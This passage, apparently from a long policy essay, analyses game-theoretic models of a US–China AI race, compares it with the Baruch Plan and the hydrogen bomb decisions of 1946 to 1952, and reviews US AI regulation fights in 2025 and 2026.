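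Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Public information can also speed up a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 proved that the Soviet Union was a close rival, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had not treated as urgent.

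These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are too few to test the model. The missile race also fits the model awkwardly, because much of it was about building more of a known weapon, and Emery-Xu and colleagues otherwise distinguish such races from races to invent a new one.

The model gives reason to worry about how close public AI test scores are. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress along a known path, and in late 2026 many AI forecasters expected such progress. Published tests at the time put Chinese models only months behind American ones, though each side still had to guess what the other had not released.

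### When one state is ahead

The worked example treats the two states as equals, but the United States leads China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a gap in capability and models when each state would rather pause than race towards superintelligence. In the model, a state that wins while racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and a pause removes that risk. The payoffs depend on the winner's advantage and on the harm from losing control, which can be many times the value of a safe win.

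The answers fall into four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, as in an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause because they fear losing control more than losing the race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. Both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, they are in Trust. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A lone racer here wins 82 per cent of the time, so this case is close to the worked example, and the prize gap has the same effect.

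These borders depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk estimate, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A government might instead put the risk at 1 per cent. If it still expected racing to bring the same gain in speed, the borders would rise to about 38 and 171. A government that thinks the risk is that small will race unless it believes losing control would be far worse than winning would be good.

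Subversion is the situation that opponents of a unilateral pause have in mind. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides behaved alike. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. If losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard races whatever the leader does. The leader still does better by pausing, despite the higher chance of losing, because racing would put its own likely victory at risk. The United States could therefore be better off pausing even if China would exploit the pause.

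According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard with little capability, or one only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is close behind will cut corners on safety to get ahead. By that standard, a gap of a few months between bitter rivals is especially dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months. This supports ChinaTalk's argument that slowing the leader also slows the follower. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up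 time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't measure China's actual position.

Gan also finds that a domestic safety rule can lower the leader's risk of catastrophe but raise the world's. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader mainly towards the end, when its systems are most capable, so a racing follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Under the model's assumptions, both countries gain if both pause, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in any assurance game.

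### The suicide region

Rational states can race even when both expect a net loss. If d is 8 in the worked example, two racing states each expect 6 − 8 = −2. A state that stopped alone would expect −2.8, so neither stops, although each would get 6 if they stopped together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls such a situation the "suicide region" and argues that no disaster is large enough to deter states from racing there.

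Tan compares the state that deploys AGI first with the state that follows. Let V be the value of AGI that works safely, π the probability that it does, D the cost of disaster to each state, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and leading beats following whenever πV is greater than I. With V = 6, π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5. If D rises to 100, they expect −48 and −50, so the advantage of leading is still 2.

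Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In the AGI race, by Tan's account, waiting offers no protection because the rival will deploy anyway. The result depends on that assumption. If neither state deployed, both would get 0, which is far better than −48. Tan acknowledges that the RAND model covers whether countries will start racing, whereas this one begins when the race is under way. The cancellation also requires that a state's restraint not make its rival more careful. If a rival that felt less pressure took longer over safety tests, π would rise for both states and D would matter again.

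The two approaches predict different reactions to a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little, since D cancels. In the worked example, an accident that raised estimates of d from 4 to 8 would lower the confidence a state needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-sixth. An accident could therefore help end a race if each state thought the other might stop, but would do little if both were sure the other would not.

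Fear of disaster can speed up a race if a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Both rivals can believe this, though at most one can be right. If a state thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, its incentive to deploy first grows by D × (0.6 − 0.4). Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

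Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D = 10, the follower would have to receive about 45 per cent of the prize for the leader to wait as long as the two states' joint interest requires. Tan also proposes that whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit worth twice D, but concedes that nobody could post that much. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more modest bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

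### Two players, one finish line, known payoffs

Some of the simplifications in these models change the answer. The models all treat a state as a single decision-maker weighing the national interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concedes that American leaders also compete for re-election every four years. A president who expects to be blamed for losing the lead now, but to have left office before any disaster, has reason to count d at less than its full value. The RAND model also assumes that governments steer their companies, but companies compete within each country, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models separately. Even if two governments agreed to hold back, half a dozen developers could still be racing in their countries, and the table for two and five teams suggests how much that might matter.

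Most of the models also end when one side wins. The evidence on followers suggests that the loser would build its own system within months or a few years, which makes second place more valuable and so weakens the motive to race. But a second system also changes the danger. Suppose that in the worked example both states eventually build AI, and that each system from an accelerating state lowers both states' payoffs by d. The two thresholds then meet at 2.4, so a state does better to race when d is below 2.4 and to hold back when d is above it. Trust no longer matters, because this is true whatever its rival does. If instead one reckless system does all the possible harm, a state whose rival races should always race too, as in the RAND model. The size of the range in which trust matters therefore depends on the kind of disaster, since the first case fits small, independent accidents and the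 second fits a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

The hardest assumption to defend is that both sides know the payoffs and agree on them. Suppose one government thinks d is 2 and the other thinks it is 5. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will race, so it races too. A government that thinks the danger is small can therefore draw in one that doesn't. The size of the prize is just as uncertain, and a mistaken belief about it has the same effect as a correct one. *To Regulate or Not*, a study of an idealised AI race, makes the same point about the belief that a race is under way.

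Even people who know the payoffs may not weigh them as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

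Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice, with players more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was weaker. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their original predictions had failed, and volunteers in a short game are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, which should have made people more careful than a shared risk would. If governments behave at all like this, seeing a rival hold back may do more to slow a race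 than better estimates of the danger.

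## The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1946 to 1952

Between 1946 and 1952, the United States twice had to decide whether to give up a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would give it up too. The first decision concerned the atomic bomb, which only the United States had, and the second concerned the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. Both times, many officials thought a limit would benefit the Soviet Union. Their argument is easier to judge than the same argument about AI because both races are over.

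### Inspection first or disarmament first

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, forecast in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could provide security after that. A State Department report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, turned this idea into a detailed plan.

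Bernard Baruch, a longtime presidential adviser, presented the American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make dangerous amounts of bomb material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. This would simplify inspection, because the mere existence of such a plant outside the authority's control would be a violation. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, which would leave no time for long debates.

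The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after this system was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft convention, countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. According to a press report of the time, *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, each country would have six months to pass its own laws against violations. The commission would work on international safeguards separately.

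To Americans, Gromyko's sequence meant destroying their bombs before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. If Stalin then built a bomb in secret, he would have the only one in the world. To the Soviet government, Baruch's sequence meant opening its mines and laboratories to foreigners and giving up its own bomb project while the United States kept its weapons. Baruch had also made the American promise subject to "our constitutional processes", so Congress might refuse to take the last step after the Soviet Union had completed the earlier ones.

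Two states may both prefer a reciprocal limit to a race, but if they can't act simultaneously, the one that acts first is exposed until the other follows. Baruch proposed to address this by proceeding in stages. Stages help when each side gives up a little at every step, but his plan left the main American concession until the end, while Gromyko's plan put it at the beginning. The American plan also let the commission decide when each stage was complete, and most of the commission's members sided with Washington.

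Baruch pushed for a vote before the end of the year and won it on 30 December by ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the victory was empty because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no control system could work without Soviet consent. The talks continued, and United Nations records show the Soviet delegation still demanding a convention banning atomic weapons almost two years after the commission started work.

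By the time of the vote, the two sides had moved closer on inspection. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, and Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. The veto may have mattered less than either side claimed. The commission noted in its report that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves, which the UN Charter allows without a Security Council vote.

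Even so, a fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. If Stalin wanted a bomb regardless of the terms, the argument about sequence only gave him a respectable reason to refuse. But the American government gained little by insisting on keeping its bombs until the last stage, since its monopoly ended less than three years after the vote.

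### The advisers' report of October 1949

*Making the H-Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that on 3 September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive air east of the Kamchatka peninsula. Experts concluded that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The test shocked most of Washington, but the physicist Herbert York, who later ran one of the two American laboratories that designed hydrogen bombs, points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that it came four years and six weeks after the first American test, just as most American atomic scientists had predicted.

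Lewis Strauss wanted to respond with a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". He was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. Its fuel is cheap, and designers can make the explosion larger by adding more of it.

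The agency put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none of them supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave the bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected to a weapon that could devastate hundreds of square miles and whose main use would be killing civilians. They still asked for more fission bombs, including small ones for the battlefield, and for research on using a little fusion fuel to make fission bombs more powerful.

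The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex that called for an unqualified, unilateral commitment never to produce the bomb. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore denied one of the five premises, that the prize was large. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

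In the minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test from outside its borders. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi were proposing a reciprocal limit, but they didn't specify what the United States should do if Moscow refused. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) concludes that Fermi reluctantly thought America would have to build the bomb if the Soviet Union did.

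### Truman's decision

The agency's five commissioners split three to two against a crash programme. President Harry Truman then sought advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and the agency's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the programme. But a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, had persuaded Truman before they reported. The chiefs argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from building it.

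On 31 January 1950 the three officials brought Truman their recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." The quotation comes from an assistant to Acheson, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, tells the story in a 1982 essay in the New York Review of Books.

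The chiefs had a good answer to the majority annex. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example, and according to Bundy, neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to think he would. But the same argument doesn't work against Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a joint pledge. Because the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, the United States had reason to ask them for a pledge as well as to race them. If they had refused, Truman could have gone ahead a few months later.

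Nobody put this choice to Truman. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea, or that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy kept the discussion to a small circle, and Truman hurried because newspapers had begun to write about the bomb. The failure of the Baruch Plan was another obstacle. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on the 1946 proposal and had seen the Soviet Union reject it. In the autumn of 1949, Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any arms control plan less strict than the 1946 one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The demand for thorough inspection therefore hindered the agreement Fermi and Rabi had in mind, even though that agreement needed hardly any inspection.

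### The proposal to hold off the first test

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to build. During 1950, new calculations suggested that the existing design would probably fail. The agency's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that the country might have to give up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs to build a single hydrogen bomb, because both needed the same scarce reactor capacity. In March 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Work soon sped up, and the government scheduled a full-scale test for the autumn of 1952.

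In the spring of 1952 Acheson set up a panel to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Bush and Allen Dulles, the CIA's deputy director. Bundy was its secretary, so his later essay is partly about a cause he had worked for. The panel urged the government to postpone its hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban all such tests.

The proposal relied on the fact that no country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, as the General Advisory Committee had explained in 1949, and on the fact that an explosion of that size would release debris other countries could detect. The United States could therefore use the kind of flights that had discovered the 1949 Soviet test to check Soviet compliance. The proposal largely avoided the problem of who moves first, because both countries only had to refrain from testing, without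 destroying weapons or admitting inspectors. If one broke the agreement, the other could test too.

The panel also argued that an American test would help the Soviet programme. The test would prove that such a bomb was possible, give Soviet leaders an urgent reason to match it, and scatter debris that might reveal something about the design. The panel thought the United States had a large enough lead in atomic bombs to delay the test safely.

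Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union could use a ban to catch up in the laboratory and then break the ban with its own test. He doubted that the United States could always detect violations from abroad, and he thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament. Acheson and the new secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and it never reached Truman. Lovett even suggested destroying the papers about it.

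### How long the lead lasted

York gives the dates and sizes of the tests that followed. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton that of a thousand tons.

| Date | Country | Force | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen device, the size of a house |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A few hundred kilotons | Bomb with some fusion fuel |
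| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | A few megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which tests one compares. People who thought the United States had barely won pointed to the nine months between the first American test and the Soviet test of August 1953. But that Soviet bomb was probably weaker than the largest American fission bomb, tested in November 1952. The gap was three years between the first true hydrogen explosions on each side, and about 20 months between the first true hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry.

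The lead did not bring the disarmament agreement that Nitze had hoped for, or anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Fallout from the March 1954 test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, and people around the world protested. According to Galison and Bernstein, President Eisenhower then considered a joint halt to testing, complaining that other countries thought "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In June, the defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss talked him out of it. The United States, which had rejected a limit in 1952 partly because the Soviet Union might catch up, rejected another in 1954 while it was ahead.

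Supporters of Truman's decision can fairly reply that he wanted to avoid coming second, which he did, and never expected to dominate anyone. Whether that was worth it depends on how bad coming second would have been.

### Whether the United States missed a chance

Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting work, it might never have had time to catch up. York tested this claim by assuming that the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 while the Soviet Union did not, and then started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States, with better computers and more experience than it had in 1950, would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months either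 way would have mattered little, because building a large arsenal after one successful test takes much longer. In the meantime, the United States would have had far more fission bombs, including some of 500 kilotons.

York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without an American success to spur it on. He thought the chance that American restraint would have led to a lasting agreement was well below 50 percent, but he considered the risk small enough to be worth taking.

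Bundy found the technical argument persuasive and the political one weak. Any president who had held back alone and then faced a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered serious political damage. He thought Truman chose correctly between his two options, and that the real mistake was never asking Moscow about a test ban.

There is good evidence that Stalin would have continued hydrogen bomb research whatever Truman did. Both countries gave the bomb high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950, and Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation. Soviet scientists already knew of the idea from their own work and from the spy Klaus Fuchs. This is a strong objection to the majority annex, which relied on American restraint to set an example, but a weaker one to a test ban, which would have allowed research to continue. Nobody proposed a ban to Stalin, and his record on research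 can't show whether he would have refused it, kept it, or broken it once his scientists were ready. If a ban had lasted until his death in March 1953, it would have passed to leaders whom York considered more interested in arms control.

Historians also disagree about how much the Soviet programme learned from the American one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the first American test may well have revealed the essential secret, that the fuel had burned under strong compression. British scientists did learn the key to the design from Soviet debris in 1955. Other scholars think Soviet equipment in 1952 was not good enough to detect this in the American fallout.

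Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work on the atomic bomb, described the Teller–Ulam idea for the hydrogen bomb as a lucky inspiration that nobody could have predicted, while Teller presented it as the natural result of earlier work. If Bethe was right, Soviet scientists might have taken years longer to find it without knowing that the Americans had succeeded, whereas Teller's account implies that they would have found it soon anyway. Both men had a stake in the dispute, since Bethe was defending colleagues whom Teller's allies accused of delaying the hydrogen bomb.

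York's argument that waiting carried little risk is stronger than the argument that an agreement was achievable. The Joint Chiefs treated a Soviet lead as intolerable without showing what the Soviet Union could have done with one, given the size of the American arsenal. No one knows whether a test ban would have held, but proposing one would have done the United States very little harm.

### How AI differs

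The General Advisory Committee could think of no civilian use for the hydrogen bomb, so giving it up would have had only military disadvantages. A limit on AI can also delay medicines and profitable products, and it restricts private companies that lobby against it. The Baruch Plan faced a milder version of this difficulty, because the same plants could produce both electricity and bomb material.

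In 1950 the United States also had a tested fallback, because it could retaliate with atomic bombs if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows how well those bombs would deter a state with superintelligence. On the other hand, restraint is more valuable in a race to superintelligence than it was for Truman, because the winner may not be able to control what it builds, whereas a government that won the hydrogen bomb race could expect to control the weapon.

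The most important difference is that training an AI model causes no explosion. The 1952 proposal could do without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb needed a full-scale test that other countries could detect. A developer can train a model in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, test it privately, and use it without releasing it. Developers can also learn a great deal from small experiments, so there is no single event for a treaty to ban. The United States detected the Soviet bomb from air samples within days, but to find out what a rival is training, a state would probably need access to the rival's chips, data centres or staff. Each government would then have to decide, as the American and Soviet governments had to in 1946, whether to let the other side's inspectors in first.

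## Which AI rules the United States blocked and which it accepted, 2025 to 2026

The second Trump administration cited the race with China both to oppose AI rules and to impose them. In 2025 it fought state AI laws, including some that mainly required developers to publish information. In June 2026 it made an American company withdraw its two most powerful models, one of them for 19 days. A government that believes in a first-mover advantage may therefore still regulate AI, but the belief affects which rules it accepts.

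### Opposition to pauses and federal rules

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because if China kept going, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His doubt was about pausing unilaterally, which left room for a pause that China also observed. He was less open to ordinary regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

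On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. He then told his advisers to write a plan for keeping American "global AI dominance", which they published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with Trump's statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, the plan depended on removing rules that the White House thought were slowing innovation, and agencies were to look for regulations to repeal, including environmental ones. The plan also encouraged agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money. The lawyers Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) noted in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*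 that the document was not formally binding.

Even this plan supported some oversight. It called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Both measures address what an enemy might do with AI, the same concern that later led the administration to accept its strictest controls.

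### The fight over state laws

Congress came fairly close to stopping states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Abiri reports that supporters warned that without the moratorium, the United States could lose an "AI arms race" to China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, said that month that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

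On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. The moratorium failed because several Republicans would not give up state laws that protected children online or stopped companies from copying musicians' voices. These Republicans also wanted the United States to beat China, but they didn't think the state laws would hinder that.

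Republican leaders again tried and failed that autumn to add preemption, a federal override of state law, to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead, justifying it by a race with adversaries for supremacy. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed the courts or Congress. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page set of recommendations for a national AI law that would override burdensome state ones. The proposal left states free to enforce their general laws protecting children, as the pseudonymous blogger Tree of Woe (2026) noted in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, and the Senate vote had made that concession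 hard to avoid.

Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. Both laws are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 after opponents argued it would help China.

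Neither law makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, so either one seems unlikely to shrink a lead over China by much. A better objection is that if fifty states each write their own definitions and deadlines, companies may spend a lot of time on compliance even though no single law is demanding. That is a reason for one national standard, but the House moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal safety law.

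### Who promoted the China argument

American technology companies were citing China to argue against regulation before frontier models existed. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for Senate testimony in 2018, in which he warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer reports that the day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

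In March 2025 the companies sent the White House their recommendations for the Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. It also argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic used similar language about American dominance to ask for quicker approval of energy projects and for the government to be able to test powerful models rapidly.

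Companies also spent heavily on politics. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's "competitive edge". That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

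People who worried about AI safety also promoted the idea of a race. Under Biden, researchers and officials who expected AGI to arrive soon used this idea to argue for restricting chip exports. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations involved. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America would win the race by selling them widely. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

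Each company used the race argument to support a policy that would benefit it, whether or not its leaders believed the argument. The same argument can support either selling chips to China or withholding them, so legislators still have to ask how a particular rule would affect the American lead.

### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win the AI race first and deal with the risks afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he thinks are wrong: that extra speed can bring a durable lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the new dangers of hasty deployment.

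#### A durable lead

Abiri relies mostly on test scores from Stanford's AI Index. On a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

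These figures exaggerate how fast the lead was disappearing. When the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores must converge, even if their abilities still differ. Chinese models were still about three to ten months behind, according to measurements from late 2026. A country that keeps advancing can hold a six-month lead for years, even if its rival eventually matches each new model. This is the best defence of the first assumption. Such a lead is useful because, for example, American defenders could look for flaws in software before a rival's models were good enough to find them.

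But a lead that a country must keep renewing is a poor reason to postpone regulation. Supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice want to write the rules after the United States has secured its lead. If rivals always stay a few months behind, the United States will never reach that point.

#### Rules that cost speed

Most of Abiri's evidence against the claim that rules slow innovation comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40 per cent. After Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge fees for its reviews and later passed other reforms, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. California's requirement that carmakers sell emission-free vehicles helped create the market in which Tesla grew.

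The examples show that a well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can work much faster than a badly run one, but not that a regulated company moves faster than an unregulated one. A review as long as the 9.9-month drug review would use up a six-month lead in AI. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulated American banks after the financial crisis and raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year.

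Abiri's evidence from China is more relevant, but mixed. Since 2023 Chinese companies have needed a government security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, so China is not the unregulated rival that American lobbyists sometimes describe. The assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri uses this case to show that China regulates too, but it also shows that a review before release can take a long time. Later reviews were faster, and eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect.

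Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who favour reviewing models before release, state the deregulatory case more carefully. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), they accept that a 90-day review is "a real cost in a fast-moving race". Ninety days is nearly half of a lead of six to seven months. They also doubt that the government has enough staff to carry out such reviews, since developers once released six models within three months.

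However, a review before release delays customers more than researchers. While officials test a new model, the company can use it internally and train the next one. The company earns money later and learns less from users in the meantime, but its research continues during the 90 days. Chinese developers also have to wait longer before they can learn from the released model. A rule that limits compute or halts training would reduce the lead far more than either a short review or a duty to publish. The second assumption is therefore true of only some rules, and the administration's general case against regulation didn't distinguish between them.

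#### Security from arriving first

Supporters of deregulation can cite an old idea in international relations that war is less likely when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. They can also point out that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If a dangerous capability is coming anyway, the United States may be safer if its own companies find it first. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" within two or three years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

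Abiri replies that racing spreads the dangers it is meant to prevent. In the near term, he expects deregulation to help propagandists and hackers. Later, it would remove safeguards against biological weapons, such as screening of DNA orders, and in the long run it would encourage governments and companies to deploy systems they can't control. He argues that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, so the leader takes on lasting risks for a few months' advantage.

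Events in 2026 partly supported each side. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Because an American company had developed such a model first, American banks received a warning that they might not have received from a Chinese developer. But the warning was useful only because hackers couldn't yet use the model too. Being first improved security when combined with restricted access, which a policy of speed without rules would not have provided.

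### The order Trump dropped and the one he signed

Mythos led some of Trump's officials to draft an executive order on reviewing frontier models. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their public release, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Participation would have been voluntary. Trump refused to sign the order on 21 May, citing the American lead over China.

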